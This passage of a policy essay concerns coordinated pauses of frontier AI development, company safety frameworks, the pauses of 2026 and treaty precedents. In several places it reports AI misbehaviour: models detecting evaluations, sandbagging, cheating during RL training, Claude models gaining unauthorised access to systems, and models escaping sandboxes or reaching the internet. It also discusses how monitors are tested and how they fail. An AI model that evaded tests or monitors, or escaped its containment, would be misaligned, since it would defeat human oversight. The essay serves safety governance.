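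To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of attempts, evaluators need about 300 attempts with no misses. To show that it misses fewer than 0.1%, they need about 3,000. They also have to count false alarms, or a monitor could pass the test by flagging everything. If agents take 100,000 harmless actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, people have to review 1,000 false alarms a day and may soon stop looking carefully.

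Those trials would be of little use if the model knew it was being watched. In METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests. They found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap. Pachocki expects models to become still more aware of tests as loss falls. Evaluators would have to hide their trials among a company's real work and compare how the model behaved when it appeared to suspect a test with how it behaved when it did not.

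The test should also measure how well a model can control its written reasoning. METR's researchers gave four models a small amount of extra training in following instructions about their written reasoning. On unfamiliar tasks, the share of these instructions that the models followed rose from 2.9% to 8.8%, which is still low. Because so little training can triple the share, a pass would have to expire when the developer trained the model further.

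Evaluators can test only existing models, but the decision is about stronger models that haven't been built. More trials can't close that gap. Smaller steps between limits would make it safer to guess how the next models will behave, but would require more frequent testing. At OpenAI's recent rate, a developer would reach a new limit about every seven weeks if limits were 0.02 apart, and about every three months if they were 0.04 apart. The parties would have to slow down to give evaluators time to finish.

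The type of milestone affects which developers have to wait for others. If the milestone is a new monitoring tool, the first developer to invent one could publish it and help its rivals qualify, which would also make it harder for a slow developer to block the others. But a tool that works on one developer's models may fail on another's, so each developer should still have to show that the tool works on its own models.

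Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, doubts that researchers will soon be able to produce strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, the first limit would last indefinitely, and every developer held at that limit would have a reason to ask for an easier test. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. The most direct way to act on that preference would be to keep the test even if no model could pass it.

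## Pauses triggered by evaluations

Under a capability threshold, a developer stops at a level it knew in advance, whereas a conditional pause interrupts work already under way because a model has failed a test or caused an incident. The pause can also apply to developers whose own models have had no such problem, since a model of similar ability probably poses a similar danger.

### The coordinated pausing scheme

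Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out the original version in 2023. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, calls it the most developed proposal for a pause. It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models.
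4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to contain it.
5. Work resumes once defined safety thresholds are met.

Suppose developer A finds, partway through training, that its model can break into well-defended networks. A stops the run and tells developers B and C. B is training a model of about the same ability, so it stops too. C continues because its models are much weaker. A traces the ability to a group of training tasks, builds a more secure environment for the model, and shares what it has learned. A and B resume when their safeguards meet the agreed standard.

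The third step is the hardest to accept. B loses time and money because of a failure at another company, and it may have only A's word that the failure was real. The parties also have to define "similar". If the definition is too narrow, B can argue that its model is different, and if it is too wide, C has to stop for no good reason. A softer rule would give B two weeks to run the same test on its own model, and make it pause only if the model failed or B missed the deadline. B could train for up to two weeks longer than under the original scheme, but it would have much less reason to refuse to join.

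Alaga and Schuett describe several versions that bind developers to different degrees. In the voluntary version, each developer decides for itself whether to stop and faces only public pressure if it doesn't, so its rivals have little reason to count on it stopping. In a formal agreement, the developers promise one another to stop. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses.

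Felstead ranks these versions by their exposure to US antitrust law, which is greatest for the formal agreement. They are harder to rank by how firmly they bind developers. A shared auditor is stricter in one respect, because a developer cannot quietly pass its own model or delay announcing a failure. But a developer that cancels its contract with the auditor breaks no promise to its rivals. A formal agreement that also gave the testing to an outside auditor would bind most firmly.

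Since 2023, companies have separately adopted most of the scheme. They test their own models, and some have promised to stop when a model fails and to resume when safeguards are ready. The scheme was coordinated because companies would also stop when a rival's model failed, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has promised to do.

### What single companies have promised

Anthropic published the first such promise in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set capability levels and the safeguards each one required, and Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces what became of Anthropic's promise.

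The promise always had an exception. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The second version widened the exception to allow Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act.

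On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise altogether, mainly because a company that stopped alone would, in its view, fall behind less careful ones and lose its ability to do safety research. It also thought the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could be very expensive. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people easily got the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast", and holds Anthropic responsible for that.

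Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later changed their minds, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. But they also point out that the promise had been useful, because breaking it would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. A report that admits to unacceptable risk and justifies going ahead will not cause the same reaction.

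Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force from 8 July, ties delay to what competitors do. It concerns "highly capable" models. Roughly, these could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or come with a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research. Anthropic commits itself to delay in two situations:

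| Situation | When Anthropic may go on |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or will soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | When it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | When its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much as theirs |

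Neither commitment applies when several developers are close together and one of them is careless. That is the usual situation, given Amodei's remark that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second commitment stops applying if even one competitor is reckless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

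The definition also leaves Anthropic a lot of discretion. METR's estimate of the speed-up at the company is close to the threshold in the policy's second test, but the estimate was very uncertain, and Anthropic decides whether a model meets the definition.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a plainer promise to pause. It defines a "Critical" capability level for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Once a model is Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. No such standard existed in 2025, so OpenAI did not yet know what would let development resume.

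OpenAI's framework also allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are fairly demanding, but OpenAI itself decides whether they are met.

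Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, writing that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones. All three companies have a reason to want a joint rule, because each has said publicly that its restraint depends partly on everyone else's.

### Anthropic's conditional offer

In June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down or pause if others verifiably did the same. It wanted safeguards against a bad actor secretly continuing development during a joint slowdown to take the lead. Anthropic also raised, but did not answer, the questions of what would trigger a pause, what would lift it, and who would adjudicate.

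According to a commentary from the National University of Singapore, "the exit criteria are absent", with no account of what alignment research would have to achieve before work could resume or how well researchers would need to understand their models. The criticism is fair, though an offer that depends on rivals has to leave some terms open to negotiation with them. OpenAI's *Our principles* is vaguer still. The company expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other AI projects to solve serious problems before going further, but it doesn't say what would trigger such a period.

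When a pause can end depends on what triggered it. If the trigger is an incident, such as a model reaching the internet through a badly configured server, developers can find the cause, fix it and resume. If the trigger is a dangerous capability, such as skill at hacking, the model still has it after the investigation, so the condition for resuming has to concern the safeguards. Requiring the model to pass the original capability test would amount to a ban on that model and every stronger one.

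Developers will try hard to avoid triggering a pause that has no end date, but if a pause ends automatically after three months, they can simply wait it out. One compromise is a short first period, perhaps 30 days, which the adjudicator can renew for stated reasons. The developer then knows that a false alarm will delay it by only a month, and that it can't end the pause just by waiting.

Adjudicators matter most when the evidence is unclear, and they need access to it. An outsider who reads only the developer's summary of a failed test has little basis for disputing it. Embedded evaluators would be better able to judge the evidence because they would already know the company's systems when the test failed.

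### The pauses of 2026

Within three months, both companies had stopped some of their work without waiting for a joint rule. On 7 August, OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). OpenAI had two separate reasons to stop work, Astra's test result and the attack on Hugging Face, which involved a different model.

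According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), right after the incident the company paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed each job to decide which could resume. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research environments and tested them with attacks. Its largest planned RL run and a significant amount of work on Astra were still on hold on 18 August. The company gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to the new, more secure environments.

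OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It published a figure only for its new monitoring system, which uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI will not pass the cost of that compute on to customers.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety. It was also the first real test of the framework's promise to halt, and OpenAI kept that promise only loosely. In 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was still rewriting the document in mid-August. By then some Astra training was already running, under requirements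 OpenAI had just written for itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model was Critical, and the company released it that month with stronger safeguards.

The Next Web reported in August that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. But on 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused its riskier RL environments (the tasks and simulated settings in which models train) for several weeks. It had also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly suspended its own.

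OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This pause covered both training and internal use of its most advanced models. It ended on 23 October, after OpenAI tightened security and barred internet access during frontier training (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*).

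| | OpenAI, July and August | Anthropic, August | OpenAI, September and October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Attack on Hugging Face; possible Critical capability in Astra | Unauthorised actions by Claude models during outside tests | Research model reached the internet |
| What stopped | Some tool use; RL on models meant for release; the largest RL run | Cyber tests; riskier RL environments | RL training and internal use of the most advanced models |
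| What lifted it | Stronger isolation and monitoring, job by job | A new classifier that blocks escape attempts, and manual reviews | Tighter security and no internet access in training |
| Who decided | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |

All three pauses share the weakness shown in the last row. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), welcomed the first two pauses but wanted predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier instead of ad hoc decisions. He also thought serious preventive controls were still missing, and the September incident a few weeks later suggests he was right about that.

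Still, the summer's events provide some evidence for the most contested part of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, notifying other developers. OpenAI's public disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and on 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An agreed duty to notify would make such searches faster and also cover failures that a company would rather not publish.

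Anthropic's investigation shows what the fourth step can involve. To test its suspicion that flawed training tasks had contributed to the incidents, the company trained a model on 80 such tasks and put it in simulations of that summer's attacks. The model tended to break out of its simulated enclosure and attack other systems, while Anthropic's public models behaved much better. The company does not claim that cheating in training was the only cause. But such a finding can help every developer that uses similar tasks, so the parties have good reason to share the results of an investigation even if only one of them paused.

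Anthropic had also used smaller stops before the summer. In February it threw away three days of RL on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of cheating, and resumed from a copy saved before the behaviour appeared. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. A joint rule could allow a rollback like the one in February instead of a long pause, as long as someone outside the company checked that the saved copy came from before the problem.

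### False alarms and missed dangers

Linking developers together changes how often each kind of error occurs. Let f be the chance that a harmless model fails a test by mistake. Over N tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)^N

If each test has a 5% chance of triggering an unnecessary pause, a developer that runs four tests a year has a 19% chance of pausing unnecessarily at least once. If five developers each run four tests and any failure stops them all, there are 20 tests and the chance rises to 64%. The developers would have to cut the chance per test to 1% to get back to about 19%.

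The link also makes it less likely that everyone misses a real danger, because one alarm stops both developers. If two developers test similar models independently, and each test misses a dangerous model 20% of the time, both tests will miss only 4% of the time. This benefit disappears if the tests share a flaw, for example if both models can tell that they are being tested.

A second test can reduce the false alarms. Suppose evaluators test 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous. They catch 40 of the dangerous models but also fail about 48 of the 950 harmless ones, so more than half of the alarms are false. If another team repeats the test on every model that failed, with the same error rates, about 32 of the dangerous models and only 2 of the harmless ones fail again. However, the other 8 dangerous models pass. A sensible rule would stop the developer of the failed model after the first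 test, because it has the most direct evidence of danger, and stop other developers only after the second, so that they would seldom stop because of a false alarm.

How much evidence to require before a pause depends on how harmful each mistake would be. If an unnecessary pause does harm C and a missed danger does harm L, pausing is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above C/(C + L). A danger 99 times as harmful as a pause would justify pausing at any probability above 1%. Being unable to rule out a danger can therefore be a reasonable trigger, and it worked in Astra's case, where OpenAI acted on its doubts 25 days before it confirmed them. But the parties will disagree about C, because a company about to launch a product has more to lose from a pause than one that has just launched.

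OpenAI applies similar reasoning to single alarms. When its new monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. A joint rule could work the same way over a longer period. The developer would have a few days to prove that a failure was an error, and if it couldn't, the pause would spread to other developers.

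Some dangers raise no alarm at the developer, such as the intrusion that Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. Even when a system raises an alarm, people may dismiss it. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Its developers were producing environments faster than the company could check them.

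If only a failed test triggers a pause, a developer can also avoid one by not running the test. Rules can prevent this by counting a missed test as a failure. How often they require tests then matters. In 2024 Anthropic moved from testing every three months to testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of other improvements, because the shorter interval had led its teams to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly. At the 13.5-fold yearly growth in effective compute estimated above, a fourfold increase takes more than six months, which is a long time to go without a test in a year like 2026.

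A model may also underperform on tests, either because its developer trained it to or of its own accord, which researchers call sandbagging. If OpenAI suspects sandbagging, its framework requires it to find a test method that overcomes the problem or use a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do. The framework also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users keep finding better ways to draw them out. The parties to a joint rule would have to agree on how much to allow for abilities that testing missed, and a developer just below the limit would argue for a small allowance.

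Testing for dangerous capabilities has its own risks. Both the Hugging Face attack and the incidents with Claude happened during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic responded by suspending such tests. That was prudent, but the same response under a joint rule could cause a deadlock, because the parties need test results to decide when to end the pause. The rule would have to exempt those tests from the pause and require them to run in a sealed environment with no internet connection.

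### Who may call a pause

If only the developer of a failed model can call a pause, nobody will pause for dangers that the developer prefers to overlook. But if any party can call one, a rival can do so to gain ground. Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader and its models are too weak to count as similar, so the pause would not cover them. If it persuades the others that the leader's model is dangerous, and the leader stops for three months, the gap shrinks by half. The follower could even do this sincerely, because people find it easy to believe in dangers that would delay their competitors.

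A follower whose models do count as similar can deliberately build a model that fails the test and report it honestly. The third step of the scheme then stops the leader as well. Both would lose the same amount of time, but the follower might prefer that if the leader was about to launch an important product.

An independent adjudicator could prevent most of this. Any party, employee or outside researcher could submit evidence, but only the adjudicator could order anyone else to pause. The rule could also require a company that calls for a pause to stop its own comparable work first, even if its models are weaker. That would discourage honest calls as well as frivolous ones, so it should not apply to employees or outside researchers, who have no training runs to stop.

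People would still be suspicious whoever made the decision, as they were when Anthropic's June offer followed its reported stock market filing. Nolan observed that by September the two companies seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. If calling a pause improves a company's reputation, some pauses will be for show. An adjudicator would have to ask whether the company had planned to do the work it stopped.

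### What piles up during a pause

The overhang objection is that a pause delays the use of progress more than it delays progress itself. During the pause, companies keep installing chips and researchers keep finding better methods. When it ends, developers use everything they have accumulated at once, and AI capabilities jump. People then have less time to adapt than if the same progress had come in small steps.

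The size of the jump depends on what else the pause stops. At the rates used earlier, effective compute normally grows by a factor of G = 13.5 a year. If it can still grow by a factor of J during a one-year pause, the developers' first large run afterwards can be J times as big as their last one before it, and the remaining delay is 12 × (1 − ln J/ln G) months.

| During a one-year pause | Jump at the end (J) | Delay that remains |
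|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods improve as usual | 13.5× | None |
| Only chips increase | 4.5× | 5 months |
| Only methods improve | 3× | 7 months |
| Neither improves | None | 12 months |

In the first case the objection is completely right, because the frontier ends the year where it would have been anyway and nobody has had the chance to study the models in between. The calculation is a simplification. It ignores that a developer may not be able to put all its new chips into one run immediately, and that 4.5-fold growth in training compute partly reflects a decision to spend a larger share of chips on training.

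The objection has little force for short pauses. Two weeks of normal growth increases effective compute by about 11%, which is too little to cause a dangerous jump. The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, and each was meant to fix a specific fault. If the fix works, the pause has succeeded even if the developers later make up all the lost time.

Advocates of a longer pause can reply that progress in methods depends partly on the work a pause would stop. Researchers need large experiments to learn which ideas work at scale, and increasingly they need the best models to do the research. OpenAI's autumn pause, which covered internal use as well as training, would have slowed new ideas more than a stop to training alone. A rule could also halt data centre construction, although companies would strongly resist that if they expected the pause to be short.

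The parties can also control how the pause ends. If they allow effective compute to double each quarter after a year-long stop, a 13.5-fold backlog takes most of another year to use up, and evaluators see several models along the way. Without such a schedule, each developer would use its whole backlog on the first day for fear that the others would.

A gradual release, however, prolongs the danger of a breakout that Gan and Larsen and colleagues describe, because that danger lasts as long as the backlog does. If the parties stretch the release over a year, they have to detect cheating quickly for a year longer.

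The objection is therefore strongest against a long pause that stops only large training runs and then ends all at once. It is much weaker if the pause is short or also slows the growth of chips and ideas. Its strength also depends on what researchers can do during the pause. Amodei's argument that safety research needs capable models counts against stopping early, but a conditional pause begins when a developer already has a model that failed an evaluation. If the rule lets researchers study that model in a secure setting, they can spend the pause on the system they most need to understand. If the developer has to lock the model away, researchers must work with older ones and may learn much less before the next jump in capabilities.

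## Terms between leaders and followers

A limit worded the same for everyone can burden one developer far more than another. Suppose developer A has 100 units of compute and developer B has 25. With no rule, each would double its compute every year, so B is two years behind. The table shows both developers over three years, with A's figure first.

| | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | A's lead in year 3 |
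|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 / 25 | 200 / 50 | 400 / 100 | 800 / 200 | 4 to 1 |
| Ceiling of 100 for each | 100 / 25 | 100 / 50 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | None |
| Growth of at most 50% a year | 100 / 25 | 150 / 38 | 225 / 56 | 338 / 84 | 4 to 1 |
| Freeze at present levels | 100 / 25 | 100 / 25 | 100 / 25 | 100 / 25 | 4 to 1 |

The common ceiling restrains only A for the first two years, and by the end of that period B has caught up. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets one ceiling for all countries, and they list the loss of the US technological lead among its drawbacks.

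A common growth rate suits A much better. A keeps its 4 to 1 advantage, and the gap grows from 75 units to 253. B also falls further behind in time, since it needs about three years and five months to reach A's current level at 50% a year, up from two years at the old pace.

A freeze preserves both the ratio and the gap, so B has to accept second place while the freeze lasts.

Whether B should sign depends on what would happen without a rule. If A earns more from its better models and can triple its compute each year while B still only doubles, then after three years A would have 2,700 units and B 200, a lead of 13.5 to 1. B would be better off accepting a freeze at 4 to 1. If B is the one growing faster, the same freeze would stop it from overtaking A.

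### Making unequal terms acceptable

The parties can write the inequality into the rule as a ratio. With ceilings of 100 for A and 60 for B, B could more than double its compute while A kept a clear lead. The ratio could also narrow in stages, which avoids the sudden shifts in power that make agreements collapse. But a ratio makes one party's inferiority official, which its leaders then have to defend at home.

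A later start date for followers is easier to defend because everyone ends up under the same rule. If B may keep doubling for one year before the 50% limit applies, A's lead in year three is 3 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. If B may double for two years, the lead is 2.25 to 1. B would catch up after almost five years of doubling.

The leader can also let the follower use its models or rent its computers for permitted work. This gives the follower many of the benefits of AI without advancing the frontier. However, the leader can withdraw access in a dispute, and by then the follower may have neglected its own industry. A follower that worries about this will value access at much less than it costs the leader to provide.

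Leaders can compensate followers with money or with something unrelated to AI, such as lower tariffs. The advantage is that a follower keeps what it has already received if the deal ends. But the price is hard to set, because nobody knows what a place at the frontier will be worth in five years. A follower that believes such a place will decide the balance of world power won't sell it for any sum a legislature would approve.

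### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships faster than they could comfortably afford. In February 1922 they agreed with France and Italy to limit the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers.

| Country | Capital ships, tons | Aircraft carriers, tons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
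| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew it would settle for that. Japan had two good reasons to accept. The United States had a much larger economy and could have built a far bigger lead in an open race. The Americans and British also promised not to add to their fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, so a smaller Japanese fleet could still dominate its own waters.

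The powers scrapped old ships, abandoned many unfinished ones and mostly stopped building battleships for over a decade. But the treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns without setting a total, and the navies began competing to build cruisers of exactly that size. Another treaty, signed in London in 1930, capped them.

Many Japanese naval officers had never accepted the ratio, and after 1930 they gained influence. Japan demanded equality, gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and was free of the limits at the end of 1936. The next year it began building the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. The treaty had limited battleships to 35,000 tons.

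The shift to cruisers has a close counterpart in AI, where a cap on pretraining would push developers into reinforcement learning. The ratio is harder to copy. Japan could tolerate it because distance weakens a fleet, and because the United States had two oceans to cover while Japan had one. An AI model works equally well at any distance, so a country with 60% of its rival's compute would have no similar advantage near home. Warships also took years to build, which gave rivals years of warning before a breach mattered, whereas a developer that already has the chips can start a forbidden training run within hours.

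### Limits on strategic missiles

In the SALT I agreement of May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their missile launchers for five years at unequal numbers. The Soviet Union could keep about 1,600 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles against 1,054 for the United States, and up to 950 launchers on submarines against 710. The United States could accept this because it was ahead in bombers and in fitting several warheads to one missile, and the agreement limited neither.

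Both sides then added warheads to their permitted launchers, and warhead numbers rose steeply during the 1970s. Unequal launcher numbers were also hard to defend in Washington, where Congress asked that any future treaty not leave the United States with lower levels. SALT II, signed in 1979, gave each side the same total of 2,400 launchers and bombers, due to fall to 2,250. The US Senate never approved it, but both governments broadly kept to the limits until the United States abandoned them in 1986. The START treaty of 1991 was the first to cap the total number of warheads.

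These agreements show that rivals can accept unequal numbers in one category when each has an advantage elsewhere. The United States and China could in principle do the same, with the United States ahead in chips and China ahead in, for example, electricity supply or manufacturing. But by 1972 each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, so a few hundred extra missiles changed little. Nobody has shown that AI has a similar point past which extra capability matters little. If being ahead in AI helps the leader get further ahead, the party behind has no equivalent of the submarines that could survive a first strike and retaliate.

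Some in China also view the Cold War precedent differently. Townhall's opinion column *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* describes a meeting in Beijing where the columnist pointed out how long Washington and Moscow took after 1962 to start cooperating on nuclear weapons. A Chinese participant replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. Industrial countries first agreed to halve their consumption by the end of the 1990s, then agreed to end it by 1996. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could start ten years later.

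China and India stayed out at first because they expected replacing CFCs to cost too much. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund, paid for by richer countries, to cover the agreed extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Restrictions on trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty gave China and India another reason to join. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every member of the United Nations eventually did. Developing countries had to end most CFC production and use by 2010, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

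The CFC phase-out is the most encouraging of the historical cases, and the least like a race between frontier AI developers. Poorer countries wanted refrigerators, which other chemicals could cool just as well, and having more CFCs than a neighbour brought no military advantage. A country that wants frontier AI wants what a pacing rule restricts, and no fund can buy it a harmless substitute. Accountants could also calculate the cost of converting a refrigerator factory, whereas no one can put an agreed figure on staying behind in AI.

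The Montreal Protocol's grace period would only partly suit AI. Late starters used so few CFCs that a ten-year delay did limited damage. In AI, a single follower could reach a dangerous capability during its grace period, so the period would have to end once the follower reached the capability level that worries the other parties, even if time remained. The Montreal model fits much better for countries far below that level, which mainly want AI for medicine or farming.

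### What the United States and China could each accept

Amodei wants Washington to pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". In a September essay, he also argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing the US lead. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei admits pacing would eventually need China's cooperation but calls for restrictions that would slow China and widen the American lead.

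The objection is strong. If A and B both accept a 50% limit on growth but a chip shortage holds B to 25%, A's lead grows from 4:1 to almost 7:1 in three years. China, in B's position, would be worse off than if both grew at the same rate, and it would have given up the right to try to catch up by other means. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. Such a freeze would also make the present ranking permanent.

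There is a serious case for the pairing all the same. As Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) explains, if full recursive self-improvement is dangerous enough to justify speed limits, the United States can afford to slow its own developers only if China slows too. Controls may achieve that without China's consent. They also change what China can expect if there is no deal. Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated how much more compute the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese firms could use, under two American policies:

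| | China's chip production grows fast | It grows slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Washington lets Chinese firms rent American compute | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Washington enforces strict controls | 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 |

Fixing the ratio at 6 to 1 would benefit China only if it expected both strict controls and slow progress in its own chip industry. In the other three cases, it would do better by waiting. American officials who expect 17 to 1 would have little reason to offer 6 to 1. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are probably many years behind. If Chinese leaders are more confident than he is, at least one government will be wrong, but both may prefer to wait.

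*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one. The threat can work only if signing removes it. If the controls stay in place whatever China agrees to, they protect the American lead but give China no reason to sign. Amodei's plan would be easier for China to accept if it specified when some controls would end, for example after two years of verified compliance. But the United States would then lose part of its lead, which Amodei has promised to keep.

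Selling China more chips may not be much of an inducement either. Bessent said Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they can buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own. That is consistent with China not trusting a rival to keep supplying it. Tariff cuts might be a better inducement. The two governments have proposed cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each other, though neither has tied them to AI.

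### What the two governments have agreed

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) carried the Chinese announcement, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments. Their wording is nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither government's statement defines an incident or mentions the speed of development. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, had urged the two sides to start discussing how to pace frontier AI development, but warned against expecting a treaty.

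A hotline places the same obligations on both sides, which is probably why they could agree on it so quickly. It could still become part of a pacing rule, because the coordinated pausing scheme needs a way to notify other developers when a model fails a test, and American and Chinese laboratories previously had no such channel between them.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "some joint guardrails", and Bessent said one was that people should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. That restricts how armies use AI but not how fast either country develops it. In the same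 week, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to rented computing power in data centres abroad.

### How Chinese officials describe the risk

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Qiushi, the theory journal of China's Communist Party, published an unusually direct warning. 青原 (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay warns that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals people don't expect and might even threaten human survival. It calls for red lines that nobody may cross and for AI to always remain under human control.

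The essay does not call for anyone to slow down. It attacks "individual countries" for repeatedly imposing unilateral export controls and for forming small clubs outside the United Nations, and it opposes putting one country's security above another's. Since full agreement is unlikely soon, it proposes starting with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and disease monitoring. Amodei's plan, in which democracies agree among themselves before approaching China, looks very much like the clubs the essay condemns.

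Analysts disagree about how much weight to give the warning. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) cites Matt Sheehan, who considers it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, but notes that some may read it as the journal's own view. Meanwhile, China's laboratories are talking openly about recursive self-improvement, and Zhipu, a leading one, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*).

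A government can believe both that AI might escape control and that its rival is using the danger to stay ahead. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks Anthropic's researchers describe. So China and the United States disagree less about whether the danger exists than about who should bear the burden of reducing it. This is more hopeful than a dispute about the facts would be, because the terms of an agreement can settle how the burden is shared.

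### Learning from the leader's models

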